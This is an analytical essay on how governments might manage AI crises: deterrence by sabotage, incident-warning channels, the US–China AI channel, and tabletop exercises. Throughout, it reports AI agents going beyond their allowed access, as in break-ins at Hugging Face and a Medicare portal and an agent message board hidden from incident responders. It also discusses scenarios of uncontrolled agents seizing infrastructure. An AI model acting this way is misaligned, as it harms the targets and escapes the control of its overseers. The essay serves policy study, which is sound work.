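Some strategists expect governments to attack one another's AI projects on purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They model the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Their escalation ladder is a list of responses to a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Its main rungs are:

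- espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where
- covert sabotage, which spoils the project in a way that might pass for an ordinary fault
- overt cyberattacks, which disable it openly
- physical attacks on data centres, as a last resort

The argument for restraint starts from each state's fear that a rival with superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either fear gives a state a reason to stop the rival's project, and it probably could, because AI projects are vulnerable. A government that understands this expects that its own attempt to build superintelligence would fail and provoke an attack, so it does not try. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critical paper, summarises the intended result as a mutual slowdown instead of a race.

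Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks on foreign AI facilities, just as analysts of nuclear deterrence were not advocating nuclear war. They also contrast their approach with proposals to seize a monopoly on superintelligence or to unilaterally destroy the world's AI chips. This answers the charge of warmongering, but it doesn't settle whether the threat would work as they hope. Deterrence requires each side to believe that the other would carry out its threat, so both need to prepare real attacks.

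*Against racing to AGI* objects that the middle rungs of the ladder may disappear. Progress in AI could improve surveillance and make covert sabotage increasingly difficult, and developers could make their projects very resistant to cyberattacks. Missile strikes would then be the only remaining threat, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Escalation would go straight from spying to missiles, with almost none of the stopping points that Kahn's many rungs provided.

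A government that can sabotage a rival's project this year, but expects to lose that ability next year, has a reason to act before it is sure that the project is dangerous. The escalation ladder offers some protection by putting physical attacks last, but it does little to discourage early covert sabotage, which is attractive because the victim may not notice it.

Setting red lines is also difficult. The proposal is to deter "destabilizing AI projects", but such projects lack the visible boundary that Schelling thought a limit needs. A rival can estimate a data centre's size from its buildings and power supply, but the same computers can train a customer-service chatbot or a system for designing weapons. The two governments could agree on a limit for computing power, which would be easier to check, although a more efficient training method could make a project below the limit more dangerous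 than one above it.

Even good spies may not know enough about a rival's AI project to judge how dangerous it is. In early July, OpenAI's own incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' message board. To learn of it, a foreign intelligence service would have had to understand OpenAI's research better than the company's managers did. Poor information can lead a state to attack a harmless project or fail to act against a dangerous one.

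Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that governments would have to build and maintain stability, and that a carefully maintained MAIM can discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that deterrence will always fail, but their conclusion depends on red lines and visibility that are missing now.

Threats of sabotage are meant to prevent a race, but they also make accidents harder to explain. If each government knows that the other has plans to disrupt its data centres, it may be more likely to mistake an escaped agent, or a training run that fails because of a programming error, for sabotage, the second rung of the ladder.

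### How existing wars raise the risk

Suspicion also depends on what else is happening in the world. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* whether AI could become more dangerous because of civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not direct wars between great powers. They consider whether such conflicts could draw great powers into war, help terrorists, or make loss of control more likely.

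One can estimate how often smaller wars grow into great-power wars by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by three probabilities: that great powers join on opposing sides, that this creates serious pressure to escalate, and that diplomats fail to resolve the crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that great powers take opposing sides in 10% of smaller wars, that 5% of those cases produce serious pressure to escalate, and that diplomats resolve 90% of those crises. The chance that one smaller war leads to a great-power war is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. If faster weapons leave diplomats less time and they resolve only 80%, the chance doubles to one in 1,000, which adds as much risk as doubling the number of smaller wars.

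Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of a direct great-power war during the Cold War partly to communication between the two sides, having hours to make decisions, and nuclear red lines that both recognised. Patrons also had some freedom to deny or restrain what their proxies did. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to weaken several of these protections. Autonomous weapons leave less time for decisions, and fabricated videos can make any information received during a crisis harder to believe. Militaries also test AI in smaller wars, which may speed up competition between great powers.

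The evidence on terrorism is more concrete, but much of it concerns skills other than AI. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. Attacks began increasing before those reports, and Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge transferred so far has been human skill.

Their argument about loss of control is the most speculative. An army that is losing may deploy a system before testing it properly. A government that has lost many of its officials may give AI systems more information and authority. Fighting can also make it hard to notice a malfunction or identify whose system caused it. All three mechanisms require the parties to have very capable AI, and a commander may well prefer a slower system that behaves predictably.

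Kempkey and colleagues conclude that smaller wars are likely to increase the first two risks and might increase the third. They do not estimate the risk from direct rivalry between great powers, so they cannot compare it with the risk from smaller wars. Even so, in an AI incident, the same intrusion will seem more hostile if the two governments are already backing opposite sides in a war.

### What a warning is worth

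A government that knows about an accident can try to reduce the suspicion by telling its rival. Suppose officials in the victim's country think that 10% of incidents like the one they face are deliberate attacks. The country where the incident started sends a warning after 80% of accidents. It also sends one after 30% of attacks, as a cover story. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that an incident is an attack:

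P(attack, given a warning) = (0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%

P(attack, given silence) = (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 28%

A warning lowers suspicion of an attack from 10% to 4%, and silence raises it to 28%. Warnings help even if some are dishonest, because they are more common after accidents than after attacks.

These effects depend on the figures, as the next table shows.

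| Situation | Suspicion after a warning | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 4% | 28% |
| Warnings are rare: 8% of accidents and 3% of attacks | 4% | About 10% |
| Warnings are distrusted: officials think they follow 80% of both | 10% | 10% |
| The countries are already hostile: 50% of incidents are attacks | 27% | 78% |

If warnings are rare, each one is still reassuring, but more than nine in ten incidents produce none. Officials then learn almost nothing from silence, because they would expect it after an accident too. If they think an attacker is just as likely to send a warning as someone who has had an accident, they learn nothing from a warning either. If they think an attacker is more likely to send one, a warning may even make them more suspicious. Between hostile countries, a warning still has an effect, but the remaining 27% chance of an attack may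 be enough for a government to retaliate.

A warning system can do harm by making silence look incriminating, but it can also prevent retaliation against accidents. Suppose 100 incidents match the original example, with 90 accidents, 18 of them without a warning, and 10 attacks, seven of them without one. Suppose also that the victim's government retaliates whenever it puts the chance of an attack above 5%. Without a warning system, it would retaliate after all 100 incidents, because 10% are attacks. With the system, it would retaliate only after the 25 incidents that came without a warning, because only 4% of the others are attacks, and 72 accidents would pass without retaliation.

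Now suppose the government retaliates only when suspicion exceeds 20%. Without a warning system, suspicion stays at 10% and the government never retaliates. With one, it retaliates in the 25 cases where no warning arrives, and 18 of those are accidents, so the system has made a patient government more likely to retaliate by mistake. More reliable warnings would reduce this risk. If warnings followed 99% of accidents, fewer than one accident in the 100 incidents would go unannounced. Officials could also agree to ask what happened before they treat silence as evidence.

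A rival can also infer little from a government's silence if that government does not know that anything has happened. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record its agent's entry into the Medicare portal. If the portal had belonged to China, Washington could not have warned Beijing during that time. Beijing might have detected the intrusion on the first day and waited for an explanation, while nobody in America knew that one was needed.

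### What a government risks by sending a warning

A government that sends a warning admits that a system in its territory caused the incident. The victim may demand compensation or retaliate anyway. The message can also reveal secrets, such as the existence of an unreleased model, the kinds of defences it can defeat, or a flaw that other countries have not yet repaired. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

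The government also depends on its companies. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, points out that private firms control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. If a developer thinks its reports will reach a foreign rival, it may tell its own government less. Triolo therefore thinks domestic reporting rules must be in place before a channel can work.

Warnings can also be wrong. If a government calls an incident an accident and investigators later find that an employee caused it deliberately, its next warning will be less credible. A first message could instead include only details the recipient can check: the address the agent used, the time of its last known action, and a contact who can answer questions. Motive and legal responsibility could wait. The logistics firm's government could compare such a message with the firm's records within an hour, and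 a false cover story would be harder to maintain if it had to match them.

A joint investigation by both countries would be more convincing than one side's word, but rivals may not agree to it. Allies already share intelligence, and Chatham House recommends that they also set up joint rapid-response teams. It notes that Britain and the European Union jointly attributed a cyber threat to Russia in December 2024. It cites the origins of COVID-19 as a case where attribution went badly, because a lack of evidence led to competing accounts and political division.

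### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries' first AI dialogue took place within trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours, a few days before President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington.

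The Chinese foreign ministry's text, as quoted by The Straits Times, commits Trump and Xi to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It also announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the results in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use that term. Neither government's text defines what counts as an incident.

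Huxiu's article suggests that the cargo-ship affair led to the channel, because CNN's report came out two days before the New York talks. Neither government has made that connection. The timing is also consistent with officials having planned for months to discuss AI.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Azerbaijani news agency Report translated more of the speech into Russian in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). In that version, the two countries are creating a direct channel to notify each other promptly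 of serious incidents involving their own models.

The phrase about a country's own models could exclude incidents in which the victim doesn't know whose models attacked it. In July, Hugging Face knew for days that autonomous agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. A Chinese company in that position could not have told its government which country to blame. If the channel carries only notices from the country responsible, the victim has no agreed way to ask, "Is this yours?" That question could save the most time, because the developer may be able to answer it from its logs within a day.

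Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, although the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. In that account, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

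Bessent said on television that the leaders had also agreed that a human must always take part in significant military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the administration has not explained what counts as taking part. A commander might approve a whole operation or have to confirm each strike. The difference matters because people took part in the cargo-ship operation at several stages and still came close to boarding the ship. An analyst stopped the boarding by checking the evidence again.

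A separate round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Neither government appears to have published a result. The channel's basic rules were also still missing from their public statements:

| Question | What the two governments have stated | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | "AI incidents" in September, "serious incidents" in November | The level of harm or danger, and whether near misses count |
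| Who operates the channel? | Bessent and He lead the wider dialogue | Which office sends and receives messages, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| How soon must a message go out? | Promptly | The number of hours, and whether they run from the incident or its discovery |
| What happens next? | Nothing specific | Whether the recipient must reply, share evidence or delay retaliation |

It is also unclear whether the channel is working yet. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say in his speech that it was. He spoke of a channel the countries were still creating.

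Experts who spoke to VOA in the autumn proposed different triggers. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The hypothetical break-in would meet Triolo's condition immediately but might never meet Chan's. Triolo's is better for preventing a misreading, because the victim's government becomes suspicious when it finds the intruder, whether or not anyone has been hurt. But it would produce many more messages, and both sides would need staff to sort them.

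Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, wants the two leaders to hear quickly about incidents that affect control of nuclear weapons or similarly critical infrastructure. That would require a route from technical staff to the top of each government. The existing talks are divided between ministries, with trade officials running the AI dialogue and the two militaries holding a separate working group on crisis communication. That group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If an agent from a private company entered a naval network, officials might lose time deciding which channel to use.

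Because the AI dialogue is linked to trade, either side could suspend it in protest during a trade dispute, just when bad relations make warnings most useful. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. A separate duty desk that kept working when ministers were not speaking would reduce this risk.

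### The 1963 hotline and the call by 22 leaders

The model for warning channels between rival states is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. It carried written messages by teleprinter, although people often call it the "red telephone". It gave the leaders a direct way to explain themselves in an emergency.

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in an Indian newspaper, argues that the 1963 US-Soviet hotline is only a partial model for an AI channel. Both sides in 1963 understood what a nuclear incident looked like, but the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. The hotline also connected the governments that owned the weapons, whereas an AI channel between governments may leave out the company that has the relevant information.

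Washington and Moscow set up their 1963 hotline before the next crisis, so they did not have to negotiate how to talk during one. Chatham House recommends preparing other agreements in the same way. It cites a plan to phase out certain greenhouse gases. American officials drafted that plan years before countries adopted it in 2016. Washington and Beijing could agree now on a short form for the first notice of an AI incident, then fill in only the details when they need to send one.

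A channel between two countries leaves out everyone else. Shortly before the September summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the United Nations General Assembly. According to The Tribune, they want governments to set common standards and report serious AI incidents to one another. They also ask companies to publish safety protocols, with compulsory testing and outside review. They want the UN to consider a body, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could check compliance and call states together when AI systems cross a capability threshold.

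Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore were among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign. The call is a political declaration, so its proposals would need further agreements to become binding. Its membership limits it even more, because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-documented incidents of 2026, are both American. The signatories can share information about incidents that harmed them, but they cannot oblige the US government to disclose what an American company has found in its logs.

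Reports from victims can be valuable even before anyone has identified the source of an incident. If Australia and Germany had each found an unexplained intruder that used the same outside address, comparing notes could have shown that they faced the same incident. Chatham House considers large multilateral forums too slow for an emergency but useful for developing common language and red lines. Governments can then use those terms in private channels when time is short. The US–China dialogue could adopt a definition of "incident" that other countries also use, so that a warning to Beijing could go to Canberra or Berlin at the same time.

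## Exercises with human decision-makers

A hotline is useful only if somebody at each end knows when to use it and what to do next. Governments can practise this with tabletop exercises, in which participants take roles, then discuss and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. Researchers also use these exercises to look for gaps in plans.

### The parts of an exercise

For the invented break-in at the logistics firm, an organiser might make these choices:

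- Question: will the developer's government warn the foreign government before it knows why the agent left the test network?
- Roles: the developer's head of security, a national cyber-security official, and a foreign minister from each country.
- Starting facts: at eight in the morning, the developer's staff have found traffic to an unknown address abroad.
- Timed new information: after 20 minutes of play, the victim's government announces that a hostile state has attacked it. After 40 minutes, the developer reports a gap in its log.
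- Decisions: at each point the players choose whom to tell and what to shut down, and write down their reasons.
- Adjudication: a referee decides what those choices achieve, such as whether a shutdown works.
- Review: the players go back over their decisions and name what they lacked.

The question an exercise is meant to answer determines most of its design. An exercise about who may legally stop a system needs players who know the law, while one about misreading a rival needs somebody to play the rival. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, summarises a study in which 16 specialists agreed on 29 of 40 features of a good crisis exercise. They prioritised clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing, and did not consider realism essential. An unlikely scenario can therefore still be useful if it forces the players to make the decision the organisers want to study.

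### Who decides what happens next

In the 1820s, officers playing Kriegsspiel, an early wargame, settled each move with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow. Organisers still use both methods:

- Rigid adjudication follows fixed rules. A player who tries to shut down the agent might need to roll 11 or more on a 20-sided die.
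- Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rule but lets the referee change the result. The referee might raise the target to 15 because the agent has copied itself.
- Free adjudication leaves the ruling to the referee's professional judgement.

Another method is to have all participants estimate the odds. They write down their estimates and reveal them at the same time, and the referee uses the median. If five players put the chance of a successful shutdown at 20%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the referee uses 60%. The organisers also record the spread, because wide disagreement about whether a shutdown would work is a useful finding.

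Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargame specialist whom Epstein cites, calls the adjudicator "the dominant player" because that person controls the reality everyone else sees. Epstein measured how unstable rulings can be, using AI judges and a scripted game about the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. He had the same judge rule twice on the same 378 actions, with the same dice. Between 3% and 6% of outcomes changed when the judge adjusted a number from a rulebook, compared with 14% to 16% when it set the number alone. One of the game's published findings depended on 15 rulings. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and human referees may be more or less consistent than AI judges.

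Fixed rules are more consistent, but they can predetermine the conclusion. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two committees of the US House of Representatives defended American transport during a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent played Beijing. Each side distributed tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

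The American team spread its tokens widely, and the agent concentrated on ports and later on undefended logistics software. The scoring rewards this kind of concentration. If each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target, an attacker could put five on each of four targets and win all four. Real defenders also have to protect many places at once, so the rule isn't unreasonable, but the attacker's success partly reflects how the designers chose to score the game.

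### Testing a trigger by changing one fact

A single exercise can show that players escalated but not which fact made them do it. To find out, organisers can run the same exercise with several groups and change one fact for half of them.

Suppose a government is considering a rule that an unexplained gap in a developer's log should trigger a warning to other countries. Half the groups in an exercise receive a complete log of the agent's actions, and the other half receive one with three hours missing. The organisers assign the logs by lot and keep the roles, briefing, facilitator and time limit the same for everyone. Each player writes down a choice before the discussion starts, so that the organisers can separate the log's effect from the influence of a persuasive colleague.

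If only the groups with the gap in their log send a warning, the missing hours probably influenced their decision. If every group sends one, the gap added nothing to whatever had already alarmed them, and a simpler trigger might be enough. The organisers could then test a rung of the ladder by keeping the log constant and changing the number of affected firms from one to 11, to see at what number players go from sending an alert to requesting international help.

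A convincing result needs more groups than most exercises have. Suppose two groups see the log with the gap, two see the log without it, and only the first two send a warning. If the gap made no difference and two of the four groups would have sent a warning anyway, random assignment would still produce this pattern one time in six. With four groups for each log, an equally clean split would occur by chance only one time in 70. Adding players to a group helps less, because people who have debated a decision together no longer give independent answers.

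### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has used its "The Day After" exercise format for decades. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an AI version, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025.

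Each run lasts two hours and requires no preparation. The participants play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. At the end, the players look back at their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

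The groups differed a great deal:

| Run | Current or former top officials | Other current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to recommend a response and ways to prevent another attack.

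In the second turn, a week later, intelligence agencies confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend new measures.

### Why the responses were incompatible

In all four runs, the players argued about who was responsible for the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

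| Suspected cause | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act forcefully to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly and stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

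The United States could not easily mobilise its forces against China while asking it for deep cooperation against the agents. If the president had mobilised in the first week on the wrong guess that China was the attacker, Chinese leaders would have had little reason to trust an American request for help in the second week. But if China was the attacker, cooperating with it could reveal which American defences had failed.

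This is a harder choice than whether to act or wait, because both actions do harm if the guess about the cause is wrong. The players wanted faster attribution, including a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also looked for no-regret actions, and Smith and colleagues list three:

- strengthen the cyber-defences of critical infrastructure and military assets, including the systems that commanders use to communicate
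- isolate data centres that the attack may have compromised
- prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

"No-regret" measures can still have drawbacks. Isolating a data centre interrupts service for every customer who uses it, which may include a hospital. Extra protection for military communications could alarm Beijing, as other defensive steps can, so it would be sensible to send an explanation at the same time.

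Fear of further attacks also pushed the players towards escalation. They said that uncertainty about the coming days would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Better information about which weakness the attackers had exploited could therefore restrain escalation, even if it did not identify the attackers.

### What the players lacked

In every run, players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they did not know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. They had no list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, so they used the official list of critical sectors, which was too general for the purpose. Many robots come from abroad, so a shutdown might also depend on foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, because an intruder that controls a robot's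 software might ignore an order sent over the network.

The second turn exposed other gaps. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to organise a response. All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, a co-author of the study, has examined such weapons separately and doubts they would reliably solve the problem.

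Players also thought they needed to understand the agents' motives before communicating with them. That information may arrive late, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what citizens should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that citizens could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing about uncontrolled AI to be prepared in advance. The two governments have since agreed to create a channel, though nothing suggests that the exercise led to it.

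### Escalation thresholds in other exercises

Officials in Europe faced a similar problem in a less extreme scenario. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download.

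The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also lacked an independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had supported the wrong project. A threshold set beforehand could make it easier to act, because ministers would be applying a rule rather than singling out a company they had funded.

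The second turn shows why a threshold alone is not enough. While FlowGPT was the only problem, the government had influence over its developer, but it had no such influence over a model that people could download and run themselves. A plan to order the developer to restrict access at level 3 would then stop working, even if everyone agreed that the incident had reached level 3.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI was accidentally released and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. The players disagreed about where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lay, and their advice depended partly on this. They also disagreed on whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who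 might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help with a natural outbreak.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND scenario, in which no attack had taken place. Players learned that China was spending $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have achieved AGI and asked for government support. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

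The players had the same briefing, so their disagreement came from what they believed about the technology. More intelligence about China's programme might not have settled it. The exercises suggest that governments need to agree on thresholds for several kinds of AI crisis. But the exercises don't independently confirm one another, because they all used RAND's format and were designed to make officials confront unfamiliar decisions.

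### Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024

RAND's players all advise one government. In Intelligence Rising, a longer game about a race to build advanced AI, different players represent the United States, China and large technology companies, and they can bargain with, spy on or attack one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the game's three lead facilitators, who oversaw 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

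The games' facilitators remembered several patterns. Companies told governments that they took safety seriously but often gave it a low priority internally. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful system. In some games, players fought over Taiwan. This could disrupt the chip supply, but it only slowed AI development.

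Governments in the game tended to make policy slowly and in reaction to events. Players found it hard to reach agreements and even harder to trust them, and they often deceived each other even after promising to slow down. Good outcomes still almost always required cooperation between rivals. By the end, the facilitators were much more worried that fear of a competitor's AI could lead to war, and they had come to see an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states as critical.

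These games are now mainly a record of what informed people expected before the agent incidents of 2026. They started with a race among at least four competitors, so they cannot show how likely a race is. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and the findings came from the people who ran it. An independent party led the structured interviews, which helps, but a facilitator may still remember a game that ended in war more vividly than one in which little happened.

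Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. An American's portrayal of a Chinese leader therefore deserves even more caution. It may show what Americans expect Chinese leaders to do, which matters in a crisis, but it is weak evidence of what those leaders would do.

### The Canadian scenario workshop

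*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered how AI might develop by 2030. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister, organised the workshop with a Canadian think tank. The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

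| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little more capable than today, and easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but below human level, and mostly controllable | Gradual loss of human influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
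| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

The workshop's scenarios describe whole futures, so they test strategies more than minute-by-minute decisions. They can also reveal conflicts between strategies for different futures. If AI stalls, Canada should encourage companies and agencies to adopt it, but wide adoption is part of what makes the second scenario dangerous. A government that doesn't know which future it is in could promote AI in ordinary office work while limiting its use in missile launches and critical infrastructure, and the recommendations include both.

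One recommendation is that AI powers should consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that a dispute does not escalate suddenly or by accident. Both sides would know this ladder of responses in advance, unlike the covert sabotage in the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors.

### How much the exercises can prove

The participants in these exercises were not a random sample of decision-makers. In the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts, and RAND invited officials partly because they had worked on AI or expressed an interest in it. A finance minister who has never thought about AI might react differently. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so a difference between the junior analysts in the third run and the officials in the fourth could be due to either the participants or the changes to the scenario.

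Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control in the script, which confirms it in the second turn whatever the players decided in the first. This makes the runs easier to compare, but players never find out whether an early shutdown would have stopped the agents. No one played China, so the conclusion that confrontation would rule out later cooperation is the American side's forecast, though a reasonable one.

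Facilitators can influence the outcome without intending to. In the Day After format, the facilitator chairs the meeting, chooses when to move on and can ask more questions about a military option than a diplomatic one. RAND's analysts then decide from written notes which issues were most important. Organisers could rotate facilitators and publish the players' private answers alongside the observers' summary.

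Nobody is harmed by a bad decision in an exercise, even one as drastic as closing every port in the country. This could make players bolder than they would be in office, or they could be more cautious because colleagues are watching and there is no real attack to stop. Determining which effect is larger would require comparing the exercise with a real crisis.

The most serious omission in tabletop exercises may be that they don't test how quickly a warning reaches the people who can act on it. An exercise begins with those people already in one room and an expert ready to brief them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's warning went unread at first and then moved slowly through the government. Organisers could test this stage by sending an unannounced practice message to the real address at night and recording how long it takes to reach somebody who can act.

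Despite these weaknesses, an exercise can provide good evidence that something is missing. If no one at the table can name the official who may order a cloud region shut down, one run is enough to show a problem. The organisers should check afterwards whether no official has that power or the players did not know who does, but either would delay a real response. An exercise can also show that two plans conflict, such as mobilising against China and working with it, and that finding doesn't depend on how often either situation arises.

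These exercises cannot establish probabilities. If a real government would retaliate half the time, and four groups represented it perfectly, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them recommended retaliation. More runs would reduce this uncertainty but not the bias from who plays and what the script contains. Even the hundreds of simulations run by RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI could not show how often AI agents will attack a city.

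### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Planners do not need such probabilities if they ask which abilities a government would need in many different crises. Defence and homeland security departments already use this approach, called capability-based planning. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with ranking risks and preparing for the highest-ranked ones. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

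A collection of scenarios can be biased too. Of 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to make such choices visible with a fixed procedure:

1. They choose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
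2. For each class they choose three yes-or-no axes. For cyberattacks, these are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether access to the AI is concentrated in few hands, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three axes give 2³ = 8 combinations, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each. If several fit, it takes the more severe.
3. They define each capability as an action and a target, such as containing an AI model or containing computing power.
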